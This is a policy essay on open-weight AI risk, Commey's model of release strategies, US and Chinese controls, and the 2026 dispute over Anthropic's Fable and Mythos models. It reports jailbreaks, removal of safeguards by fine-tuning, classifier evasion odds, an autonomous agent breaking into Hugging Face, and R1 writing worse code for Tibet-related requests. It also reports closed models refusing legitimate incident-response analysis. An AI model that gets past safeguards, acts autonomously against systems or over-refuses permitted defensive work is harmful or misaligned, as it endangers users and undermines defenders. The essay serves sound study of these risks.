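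Military users have reason to want weights because they can run a model they hold on a network with no outside connection, and no supplier can change it or switch it off. Commey describes a national-security memorandum of June 2026 that lets agencies adapt open-source systems when ordinary commercial access does not suit the mission, and directs them to prevent suppliers from disabling or altering systems they depend on. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, calls open weights an instrument of state control, because a government that holds the weights no longer depends on a company's policies or finances. This is an argument about incentives, not a record of what commanders have asked for. It also does not show that an army needs weights to be released publicly, since a supplier can provide the army's own copy under contract.

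Publishing a model's weights also makes the model available to any country's military. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy, had adapted an older version of Meta's Llama model for military intelligence, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. Days later Meta gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama, but it had no way to revoke the Chinese researchers' access.

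### How far open models trail, and how long their safeguards last

In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes about language models, used general benchmark scores to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. He estimated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had estimated four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten months in 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures do not show whether the gap grew between July and October. The figures also leave out the stronger models that closed developers have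 not released.

Cost matters as well as ability. AISI estimated that using 100 million tokens on a simulated attack would cost, at list prices, about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although a weaker model may fail every time.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites AISI's finding that users can train away an open model's safeguards within minutes, and that current methods do not prevent it. Closed models have a similar weakness if the developer lets customers train their own versions, and researchers have removed GPT-3.5's safeguards this way through OpenAI's paid service. But OpenAI can inspect what customers submit and close their accounts.

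Removable safeguards still deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove them, but developers put very different amounts of effort into them. In 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested models with a common jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets past safeguards. DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8%. CAISI could be biased because its department promotes American exports, but bias is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

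Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data may be a longer-lasting safeguard. Researchers at AISI and the non-profit group EleutherAI showed in 2025 that small models trained without texts useful for biological weapons resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material. A user could still give such a model the relevant documents. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because a model that knows nothing about software flaws cannot help repair them.

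### Whom does withholding delay?

The usual argument for withholding an AI model is that it gains time. Commey asks who is delayed and builds a mathematical model based on the answer. In it, a developer has finished an AI model with both harmful and protective uses and has four choices: sell controlled access, give selected defenders an early copy and publish later, publish immediately with safeguards, or publish immediately with hardly any.

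Commey divides everyone else into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence services and organised criminals, can steal weights, use distillation or wait for a foreign equivalent. Opportunists mostly use whatever is free and easy. Defenders include the many people who maintain software and protect ordinary organisations.

The main variable is how quickly each group finds an adequate substitute if the developer withholds the model. Commey assumes that a group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Release gives the group access immediately. Its expected capability at time t therefore rises by

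q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to that group. A group with a high λ gains little from release because it would probably have found a substitute anyway.

Here is the position after one year, with Commey's illustrative rates for attackers and defenders, no other source for opportunists, and q equal to 1 for all three:

| Group | λ per year | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year | What release adds |
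|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 12.6 months | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 17.1 months | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunists | 0 | No substitute | 0% | 100 points |

In this example, withholding the weights holds back opportunists most, then defenders, then sophisticated attackers. When sophisticated attackers have few other sources, withholding holds them back more than it does defenders. If λ is 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 82 points for attackers and 22 for defenders. Attackers may also gain more from release if the model is five times as useful to them as it is to defenders, even if they would have found a substitute sooner.

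Commey ranks the four choices by adding up the benefits of access, the harm from opportunists, the nuisance of safeguards for honest users, and a one-off penalty for releases that can't be undone. With the baseline figures, early access for defenders followed by publication narrowly beats immediate publication with safeguards. Commey then tries 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards comes first in 44% of them, early access followed by publication in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and publication with few safeguards in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey varies the assumptions over narrower or wider ranges, permanent control comes first in 8% to 32% of combinations.

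Early access helps only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders do so at a rate of μ per year and the early period lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the attackers' rate. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights. Had it reserved those days for defenders, Commey's baseline rates (μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95) would have given them a 7% chance. Six months would have given them 60%.

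Commey's model is less useful for judging catastrophic risks. Commey chooses a figure for the expected loss from an irreversible release rather than estimating it, and the baseline is only slightly more than one year's benefits from open access with safeguards. If an AI model had a real chance of helping someone start a pandemic, that loss could be far larger than everything else in the calculation, and permanent control would be the better choice at almost any plausible rates. Defenders would also gain less from such a model, because they can patch a server in a day but need months to make and distribute a vaccine. Open release is therefore much easier to justify for a model that is good at finding software flaws than for one that is good at designing viruses.

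### Does restriction push users somewhere worse?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a different case against restriction. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the chips needed for AI. Most governments cannot train a frontier model, so they must either download one or send their data to a foreign company. If restrictions prevent downloading and nobody offers a supervised alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and tools their employers have banned. Authorities would then see less of what people do with AI. Gomes would rather build safeguards into the chips, which could record or limit what people run on them.

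The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Gomes cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees used prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that people ignore office rules, but not that limits on publishing weights would have the same effect. American companies' use of Chinese models is more relevant. They chose these models mainly because they were cheap and good enough, and they would presumably use more of them if the US government stopped American developers from publishing competing models.

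A Chinese model is not always less accountable, though. When Airbnb runs Qwen through an American provider, that provider can monitor its use and has to obey American courts. No provider oversees a model that a criminal runs on their own machines, whichever country it came from. Restricting the most capable models can also work until an open equivalent appears, because users have no open substitute to switch to. At present, an equivalent would take between three and seven months to appear.

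Commey describes an incident in which restriction did hold up defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Its staff first tried to analyse the attacker's more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial closed models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, a free Chinese model that they ran on their own machines. The American company OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards.

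The incident is good evidence that filters can hamper honest people in an emergency, but it does not show that developers must publish their weights. A closed developer could give verified investigators emergency access, as Commey also suggests. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on commercial services and having a vetted model ready to run on one's own machines.

### Should America ban Chinese open models?

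After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, US officials considered limits on government purchases, security warnings and regulatory pressure instead of an outright ban, according to an Axios report relayed by *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. It had not done so by mid-October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making American companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. The aim was to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

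DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, a Chinese model, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor built one of its own models on a version of it. A US government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. A ban on Chinese models would raise costs for these companies and send customers to OpenAI, Anthropic and American open-weight developers. Officials who favour a tougher line worry more about dependence, and suspect that Beijing is using cheap models to make American businesses reliant on them.

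A ban on Chinese AI models would do very little to prevent catastrophic misuse. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, points out that downloadable weights could make the ban nearly impossible to enforce. Large companies would obey it, but criminals would not, and it would not apply to foreign spies.

A better safety argument is that the models themselves may have faults. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 produced seriously insecure code in 19% of its tests, but in 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental result of political training rather than deliberate sabotage. Either way, a power company would want to know before using such code. Disclosing a model's country of origin is easy and would at least tell customers where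 to look. But a country label is a poor substitute for testing, and American models can contain dangerous faults too.

### Beijing may limit them first

Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), which carries that report, adds that the limits might apply only to future models. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a graded system. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, but the state would bar them from publishing the most sensitive models or restrict those models to domestic use.

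The companies have a lot to lose because they win foreign customers with cheap, open models. The draft rules of October 2026 largely spared them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies but exempted access through apps and websites, as well as technology already in the public domain. Exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licences. Nine days later, Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reported that an account linked to the state broadcaster had told AI companies to keep selling as usual.

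If the stricter ideas had prevailed, they would probably have slowed the spread of dangerous abilities more than any American ban, because the best open models are Chinese. Beijing's interest in denying technology to the United States would have reduced misuse worldwide, while the commercial interest of Chinese developers works against that. The ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its reasons, citing AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. But models kept inside China would also be harder for foreign researchers to test, and defenders elsewhere would lose tools like the one Hugging Face used.

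### The review that leaves open models out

In August 2026 the White House showed companies its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Unnamed people briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national-security risks. It states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The government gets 30 days to review each covered model, during which the developer has to store the model securely and limit its own employees' access.

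This is backwards for safety, because the weeks before publication are the only chance to catch a danger in an open model.

The exemption does less harm while open models trail closed ones. Officials who review a closed model in January know roughly what an open model will be able to do by April, or by July in the case of hacking. This warning is valuable if they use it to get software repaired, although the framework's secrecy makes that harder. The review is less useful as a test of the later open model, which may have different abilities and will reach people who can remove its safeguards.

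A review that included open models would still have missed many of the best ones, because Chinese developers would be very unlikely to give unreleased models to the US government. Reviewing only American models would also delay them while their Chinese competitors published freely. These are fair arguments against reviewing every open model, but not against reviewing the few that could be dangerous. As Axios describes the definition, an American company could train the most capable model in the world and publish its weights without falling under the framework.

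The exemption suits Nvidia, Meta and Amazon, as well as the administration, which wants American models to spread. A narrower exemption would serve safety better. Before publication, the government could review only those American open models that come close to the best closed models in biology or hacking. It could test them with their safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Most open releases would face no delay, and the rest would wait about a month.

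## Who may use a model that can hack: Mythos and Fable

The White House drew up its review framework because of a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The model could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. As Nolan (2026) reported that day, Anthropic feared that it would make large cyberattacks more likely and did not offer it to the public. The government agreed that few people should have such a model but disagreed with Anthropic about who they should be. In June, a government order took the company's newest models offline around the world.

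### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Eleven outside partners joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and the company offered up to $100 million in free use.

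Partners use the model to search their own code for flaws and test whether an attacker could exploit them. The model can also suggest repairs. A partner's staff must then confirm that each flaw is real, write and test a patch, and get customers to install it. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described checking and patching them as the new bottleneck.

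When a developer calls its own model dangerous, it also advertises how powerful the model is. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, suspect that such announcements partly serve companies that constantly need new investment. But outside tests support the warning about Mythos Preview. The model solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. It was also the first model to complete a test used by Britain's AISI, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network has weak defences, so the result does not show that the model could hack a well-defended bank.

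Some claims about Mythos were exaggerated. In June Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him the model broke into almost all of America's classified systems within hours. An American official later said Warner had misunderstood, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). NSA staff had been using Mythos in an authorised test of internal networks.

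### How many defenders are too many?

Later in April, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the first 50 or so. The Next Web reports that the White House objected because it feared misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work.

The fear of misuse had some basis, because a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced. Each organisation added raises the risk of a leak. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each organisation had a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% with 50 organisations, 45% with 120 and 63% with 200. But leaked access does less damage than stolen weights, because Anthropic can close the account once it notices.

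The worry about computing power is harder to count as a safety reason. The NSA was among the users, but in April it was unclear what the agency was using the model for, according to Axios. Reserving capacity for the NSA makes people safer only if its work prevents more attacks than a water company or a maker of hospital software could prevent with the same access.

The patching bottleneck is a reason to add members that maintain their own software, such as a supplier to power companies, because they can repair the flaws they find in it. Another firm searching the same public code as everyone else would mostly add to the list of unrepaired flaws.

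On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and health care, and said it had worked closely with the government for several weeks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), drawing partly on *The Washington Post*, reports, however, that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the *Post* belongs to Jeff Bezos, the executive chairman of Amazon, which soon played a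 large part in the dispute.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in a long list, since partners may become paying customers. A long list was probably still safer, because it estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. But limited access is only safer than general release if someone checks the members carefully. If Anthropic did let in 50 organisations before officials had seen their names, it weakened its case.

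### The NSA's part in the new review

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI the same day. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the review works like this:

1. The director of the NSA decides, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
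3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, with a view to protecting critical infrastructure.

A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order calls the arrangement voluntary and states that it authorises no licensing requirement. It also tells the Treasury to form a clearing house where agencies and companies would divide the search for flaws, check what they find and decide what to patch first. Since patching is the bottleneck, the clearing house may do more for safety than the review.

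The review also creates a conflict of interest. For up to 30 days, an agency that breaks into foreign computers has a model that finds unknown software flaws, while the people who maintain the software do not. The order provides for limits on how agencies use the model during that time, but leaves the details to a framework that the White House finished in August and kept secret.

### Why the government acted on 12 June

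On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards against hacking and other dangerous uses. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards good enough to release such abilities generally, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. The company later said that it had doubled the staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so they may have been nearly ready when it wrote that. But it may also have hurried the release, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and competing hard with OpenAI and Google.

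Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan add that Jassy told Bessent he was also worried about other companies' models. At least five more companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

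Late the next afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that night. According to an American official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick after realising the order would have this effect, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

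The two sides disagree about most of what led to the letter. The administration's account comes from a public post by Trump's adviser David Sacks, described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, and from unnamed officials, some quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic's account comes from its own statements and from people close to the company.

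| Point in dispute | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Anthropic knew that users might jailbreak Fable and released it anyway | The government helped to test Fable and approved the release |
| The request | Officials pleaded for hours for a repair or a withdrawal, and Amodei refused | The government gave 90 minutes' notice and no details |
| The jailbreak | It let users operate a cyberweapon | It turned up minor flaws that people already knew about |
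| Other companies' models | None surpassed the level that Mythos had set | Several could do the same thing |
| China | A China-linked group may have got into Mythos | Officials did not mention this when they discussed the jailbreak |

Lutnick gave another reason in his letter, warning of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. This fits with the worry about the jailbreak, because if Fable's safeguards failed, a foreign spy with an ordinary account could use abilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell. Officials had about a day to judge a technical report on a model with exceptional hacking skills, so it was reasonable to ask for a pause while they checked.

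They also say they did check. A senior White House official said that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to a Politico report relayed by We Got This Covered. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks itself. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that no other department had to approve the letter.

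Even before anyone found a jailbreak, the agencies had reasons to want control over these models. The NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls since before Fable's release, according to the *Post*, and the enlarged Glasswing list had damaged officials' trust in Anthropic. The Pentagon was in court with the company over the military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. The jailbreak probably alarmed officials, but it also gave some of them a chance to do what they already wanted.

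Amazon's warning is harder to explain by self-interest. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, so Amazon stood to lose money if the models went offline. Its researchers were therefore more likely to be sincerely worried, though they could still have misjudged how serious the problem was.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that Amazon's researchers used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, mentions the flaws but not the exploit code.

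Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did not stop a foreign spy from doing anything in Amazon's report, because the spy could have used a Chinese model instead.

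These tests show that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but the same technique might also have led Fable to flaws that only a model of its strength could find. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no such ability. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings. She got the report from Anthropic, so her review was not fully independent. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

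Anthropic's defence depends on how its classifiers work. These are small AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, so someone who gets slightly past them reaches only harmless or borderline tasks. Anthropic says Amazon's technique got no further than this. It contrasts such minor jailbreaks with "universal" ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous tasks, and says nobody had found a universal one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

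To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more honest programming work. Because attackers are rare, even a small error rate affects many honest users. Suppose that 1,000 out of ten million coding requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 990 malicious requests and about 100,000 honest ones. (Only the 99% comes from Anthropic, and it applies to one technique.)

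Blocking 99% of attempts does not stop a persistent attacker either. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse, which protects better against someone who keeps trying.

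The public knows CAISI's opinion only secondhand. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. An American official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first repairs as not good enough. Both accounts could be true, because a safeguard can be stronger than any competitor's and still fall short of what an agency wants. But if CAISI did consider the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, its opinion counts against the shutdown.

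The jailbreak was minor, judging by the public evidence. Secret evidence could change that judgment, especially if it showed that the technique worked on harder targets or that Chinese spies had used the model.

### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Congress had not passed a law for recalling unsafe AI models, so the Commerce Department used export law. Its argument seems to go as follows:

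1. Export law covers technology as well as physical goods.
2. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country.
3. The department can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation.
4. Letting a foreigner use Fable or Mythos amounts to releasing it to that person.

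Lawyers mainly doubt the last step. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and that it said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the controls already covered such access.

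The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access gives away part of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters with the example of ordinary software, where showing a foreign employee the source code can be a deemed export but handing over the finished program is not, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out much of the source code from it. Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some answers, such as attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology. This could justify controls on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work.

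The letter's scope is another weakness, because it cited a rule about military intelligence users from a short list of countries but applied to every foreign national. Such letters are common in the chip trade, where they usually concern particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one's breadth unprecedented. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". At least one company sued the government over the letter, on 23 June.

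Export law is also poorly suited to the safety problem because it sorts people by nationality. On paper, an American criminal could have kept using Fable, while the security staff of a British hospital could not.

The letter changed what the voluntary review means. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the review is voluntary in name only. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the president, but Kessler's words support its conclusion. A review that developers cannot ignore could improve safety, and Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. But the next developer cannot learn from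 private letters to single companies how strong its safeguards have to be.

### Who lost access

The shutdown hurt many of the organisations that Anthropic had set up Glasswing to help. Samsung, SK Hynix and South Korea's public internet security agency had joined barely ten days earlier, according to Herald Business. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that the order also surprised America's closest intelligence partners, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 too. Defense One writes that these included the teams that try to break into the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, because their permission to use the model came through Glasswing. The agency may have kept earlier versions.

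Foreign employees of AI companies were the other large group. Graylin and Rosenwasser (*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, 2026) say up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and argue that such a ban shuts out most of the laboratories' engineers. That is an exaggeration, because many foreign-born people are citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not apply to them. Rozenshtein argues more modestly, and more convincingly, that the ban could exclude some of the researchers who would have to repair the safeguards.

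The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) explains that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on rules for releasing future models, and to report malicious use. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government, even though it no longer needed a licence.

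On safety grounds, the order's main fault was treating the two models alike. The jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic relied on choosing its users carefully, which Amazon did not question in its report. Pausing Fable alone for a few days would have given officials time to study the report, and the harm would have fallen mostly on Anthropic's revenue and its ordinary customers. Anthropic could have offered this itself, and if Sacks is right that it refused, it put sales ahead of a modest precaution. Withdrawing Mythos 5 as well stopped selected defenders from using it to look for flaws, while attackers kept whatever tools they already had.

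If Anthropic had won, Fable would have stayed online with a jailbreak that seems to have given attackers little they didn't already have, and the company would probably have fixed it anyway. But the dispute led Anthropic to promise the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, as well as computing power for the government's tests. Both could help when somebody finds a worse jailbreak.

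The damage to allies' trust may last longer than the shutdown. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch". Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe spent heavily on its own system. Allies that cannot afford their own frontier model may turn to open-weight models.

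### Nonproliferation or an adaptation buffer?

Restricting who may use Mythos resembles governments' efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. According to this view, a few malicious people could cause a disaster with a capable enough model, so governments must keep such models from them for as long as possible.

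Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, disagrees. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she proposes that society use "adaptation buffers" to prepare, an approach she calls more realistic and less authoritarian. An adaptation buffer is the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). The first developer to reach a capability usually spends the most on it, and others can soon reach it for less, so a government that wants to keep it scarce has to watch more and more people and computers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

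The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one important respect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training a frontier model, but much less of one for running a published model.

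Glasswing tries to make use of an adaptation buffer. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. The following month, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, and Woodward and Rogoyski report how it compared with the leading American models:

| Test | Leading American models | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | 28.5 steps | 17 steps |
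| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 6 or 7 | 1 |
| Flaws in a browser component, out of 41, that the model used to run its own code | 20 on average | 0 |

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 exactly 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The buffer was already running out for attacks on weakly defended networks, because Kimi K3, which anyone could soon download, sometimes completed an attack that no model had managed before Mythos. The buffer remained for the harder work of turning browser flaws into attacks. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, so an ordinary customer could have done less with them.

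A buffer doesn't help if defenders don't use it. Many hospitals and small utilities run old software that its makers no longer patch, and they will be no safer after a year's warning than after a month's. People who favour nonproliferation are right to stress this, and their case is stronger in biology, where defences take longer to prepare.

The two approaches are compatible, because keeping a capability from attackers, as chip controls can do for a while, gives everyone else more time to prepare. But the June order did little to delay Chinese developers, except perhaps by interrupting distillation, and it took away tools that defenders could have used in the meantime.

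### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

The government soon arranged a staged release with another company. On 25 June a source told Axios that the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. About 20 companies got the model the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration approved a general release on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public a day later, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

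OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It complained that the restriction kept the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI loses sales whenever a launch slips, so complaining was in its own interest. The complaint was also partly right, because 20 companies can repair only a small part of the world's software.

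This arrangement was still much better for safety than the order against Anthropic. It started before the launch, so no defender lost a tool already in use, and it lasted only thirteen days. But few large organisations can find and fix their most serious flaws and test the repairs in that time. With the illustrative baseline rates in Commey's model of early access, defenders have about an 8% chance of getting protection in place within thirteen days and before attackers find a substitute. The nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable would have given them about a 32% chance.

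The delay was probably more useful for testing GPT-5.6's own safeguards, which OpenAI said it would keep testing during the preview. If officials also want defenders to benefit, they will have to admit more of them to the preview or extend the delay. OpenAI has a commercial reason to resist only the longer delay.

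## Publishing what safety tests find

The public has seen only fragments of the test results from the government's reviews of Fable and GPT-5.6. Companies and security agencies both have reasons to withhold such findings. During 2026 the US government disclosed less and less, while new laws began requiring more disclosure from companies.

### What publication can do

A test of a dangerous ability yields several kinds of information, and some are much safer to publish than others.

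| What testers could publish | Who could use it to reduce risk | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Defenders, customers, lawmakers | Attackers choosing a model |
| How the test worked | Other testers, who can repeat or criticise it | Developers who tune models to pass |
| The test questions | Other testers | Developers who train on them, and novices if the questions concern weapons |
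| A working jailbreak | The developer, which can block it | Anyone who copies it first |
| How the developer trained the model | Safety researchers | Competitors |

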